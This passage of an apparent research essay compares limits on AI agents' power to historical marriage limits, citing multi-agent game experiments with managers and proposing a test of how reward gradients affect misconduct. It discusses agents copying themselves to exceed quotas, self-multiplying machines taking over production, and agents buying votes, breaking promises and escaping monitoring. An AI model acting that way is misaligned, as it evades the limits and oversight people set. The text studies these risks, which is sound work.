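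Seyedin and colleagues found that Grok contributed to the common pool in 16 per cent of turns without a manager and 100 per cent with one. They credit the manager, but agents in the managed games could also talk to each other. When Grok agents could talk but had no manager, they contributed in 95 per cent of turns. Groups that mixed different models provide better evidence for enforcement, because their agents could talk with or without a manager. Without one, the contribution rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every group that included Qwen, but almost the same in the group that didn't.

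Finally, a rule is more likely to last if those who lose most from it agree to it. In Lagerlöf's model, the elite accepts fewer wives to avoid a revolt. With AI, the consent that matters now is that of the companies that own the agents. They might accept a common limit if each fears its rivals' agents more than it values its own agents' freedom. It would be risky to wait until agents hold power and then ask them to give it up. In the game with managers, groups made up of one model never voted out the manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48.

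AI also differs from marriage because developers can change an agent's motives, whereas lawmakers have to take men's desires as they are. If developers could reliably train agents not to seek power, limits on what power can buy would matter less. But Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is pursuing, and El and Zou show that training for commercial success can make behaviour worse. Rules for AI may therefore have to cover how companies train agents as well as what the agents are allowed to own.

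The other difference is that agents can be copied. A man can't copy himself to get around a limit of one wife, but a hundred copies of an agent could each stay within a quota while together exceeding it. The limit would have to apply to all the copies together, or to their owner. Copying also weakens the idea that an agent with something to lose will be careful, because if one copy takes a risk and its owner deletes it, the others can still pursue the same goal.

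Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case of copying, a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines multiply faster than they should. If nobody can reliably tell them from the others, they take over production, and nothing is left for people to consume. The model shows why a limit on each agent's wealth could fail without a limit on the number of agents, though it isn't a forecast.

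### An experiment with fixed motives

To test the reward gradient, researchers would have to keep the same model and change only how much more the winner gets. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) comes close. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, and multiplies all the payoffs by the same number. This changes the stakes but not the gradient that matters for a gamble. If what an agent has and what it could win both become ten times larger, it still needs the same chance of success to make the risk worthwhile.

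A better test could use the game with managers and divide a bonus of 20 tokens a round in different ways.

| Gradient | Manager's bonus | Bonus for each of the other four | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gentle | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Steep | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Very steep | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The average bonus is always 4 tokens, so a steeper gradient wouldn't make the group richer. Researchers would run each version twice, once with every agent staying in and once with the poorest dropping out after each election. The model, its instructions and the manager's powers would stay the same. The researchers would count bought votes, broken promises and attempts to escape monitoring.

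If the gradient drives misconduct, it should increase with the gap even when nobody can drop out. If exclusion drives it, the threat of dropping out should matter much more than the gap. Five games per condition would be far too few to distinguish these explanations. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share of games with a bought vote would require about 200 games per condition.

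The agents should also have a way to gain power that the bonus doesn't affect, such as taking computing time from each other. If a smaller bonus for the manager only makes them take more computing time, the limit has moved the competition elsewhere. Researchers could also train copies of the model in the flat and very steep versions, then put them all in the same new game. Any difference in behaviour would show that the gradient had changed the agents themselves, whereas a marriage law is not supposed to change men themselves.
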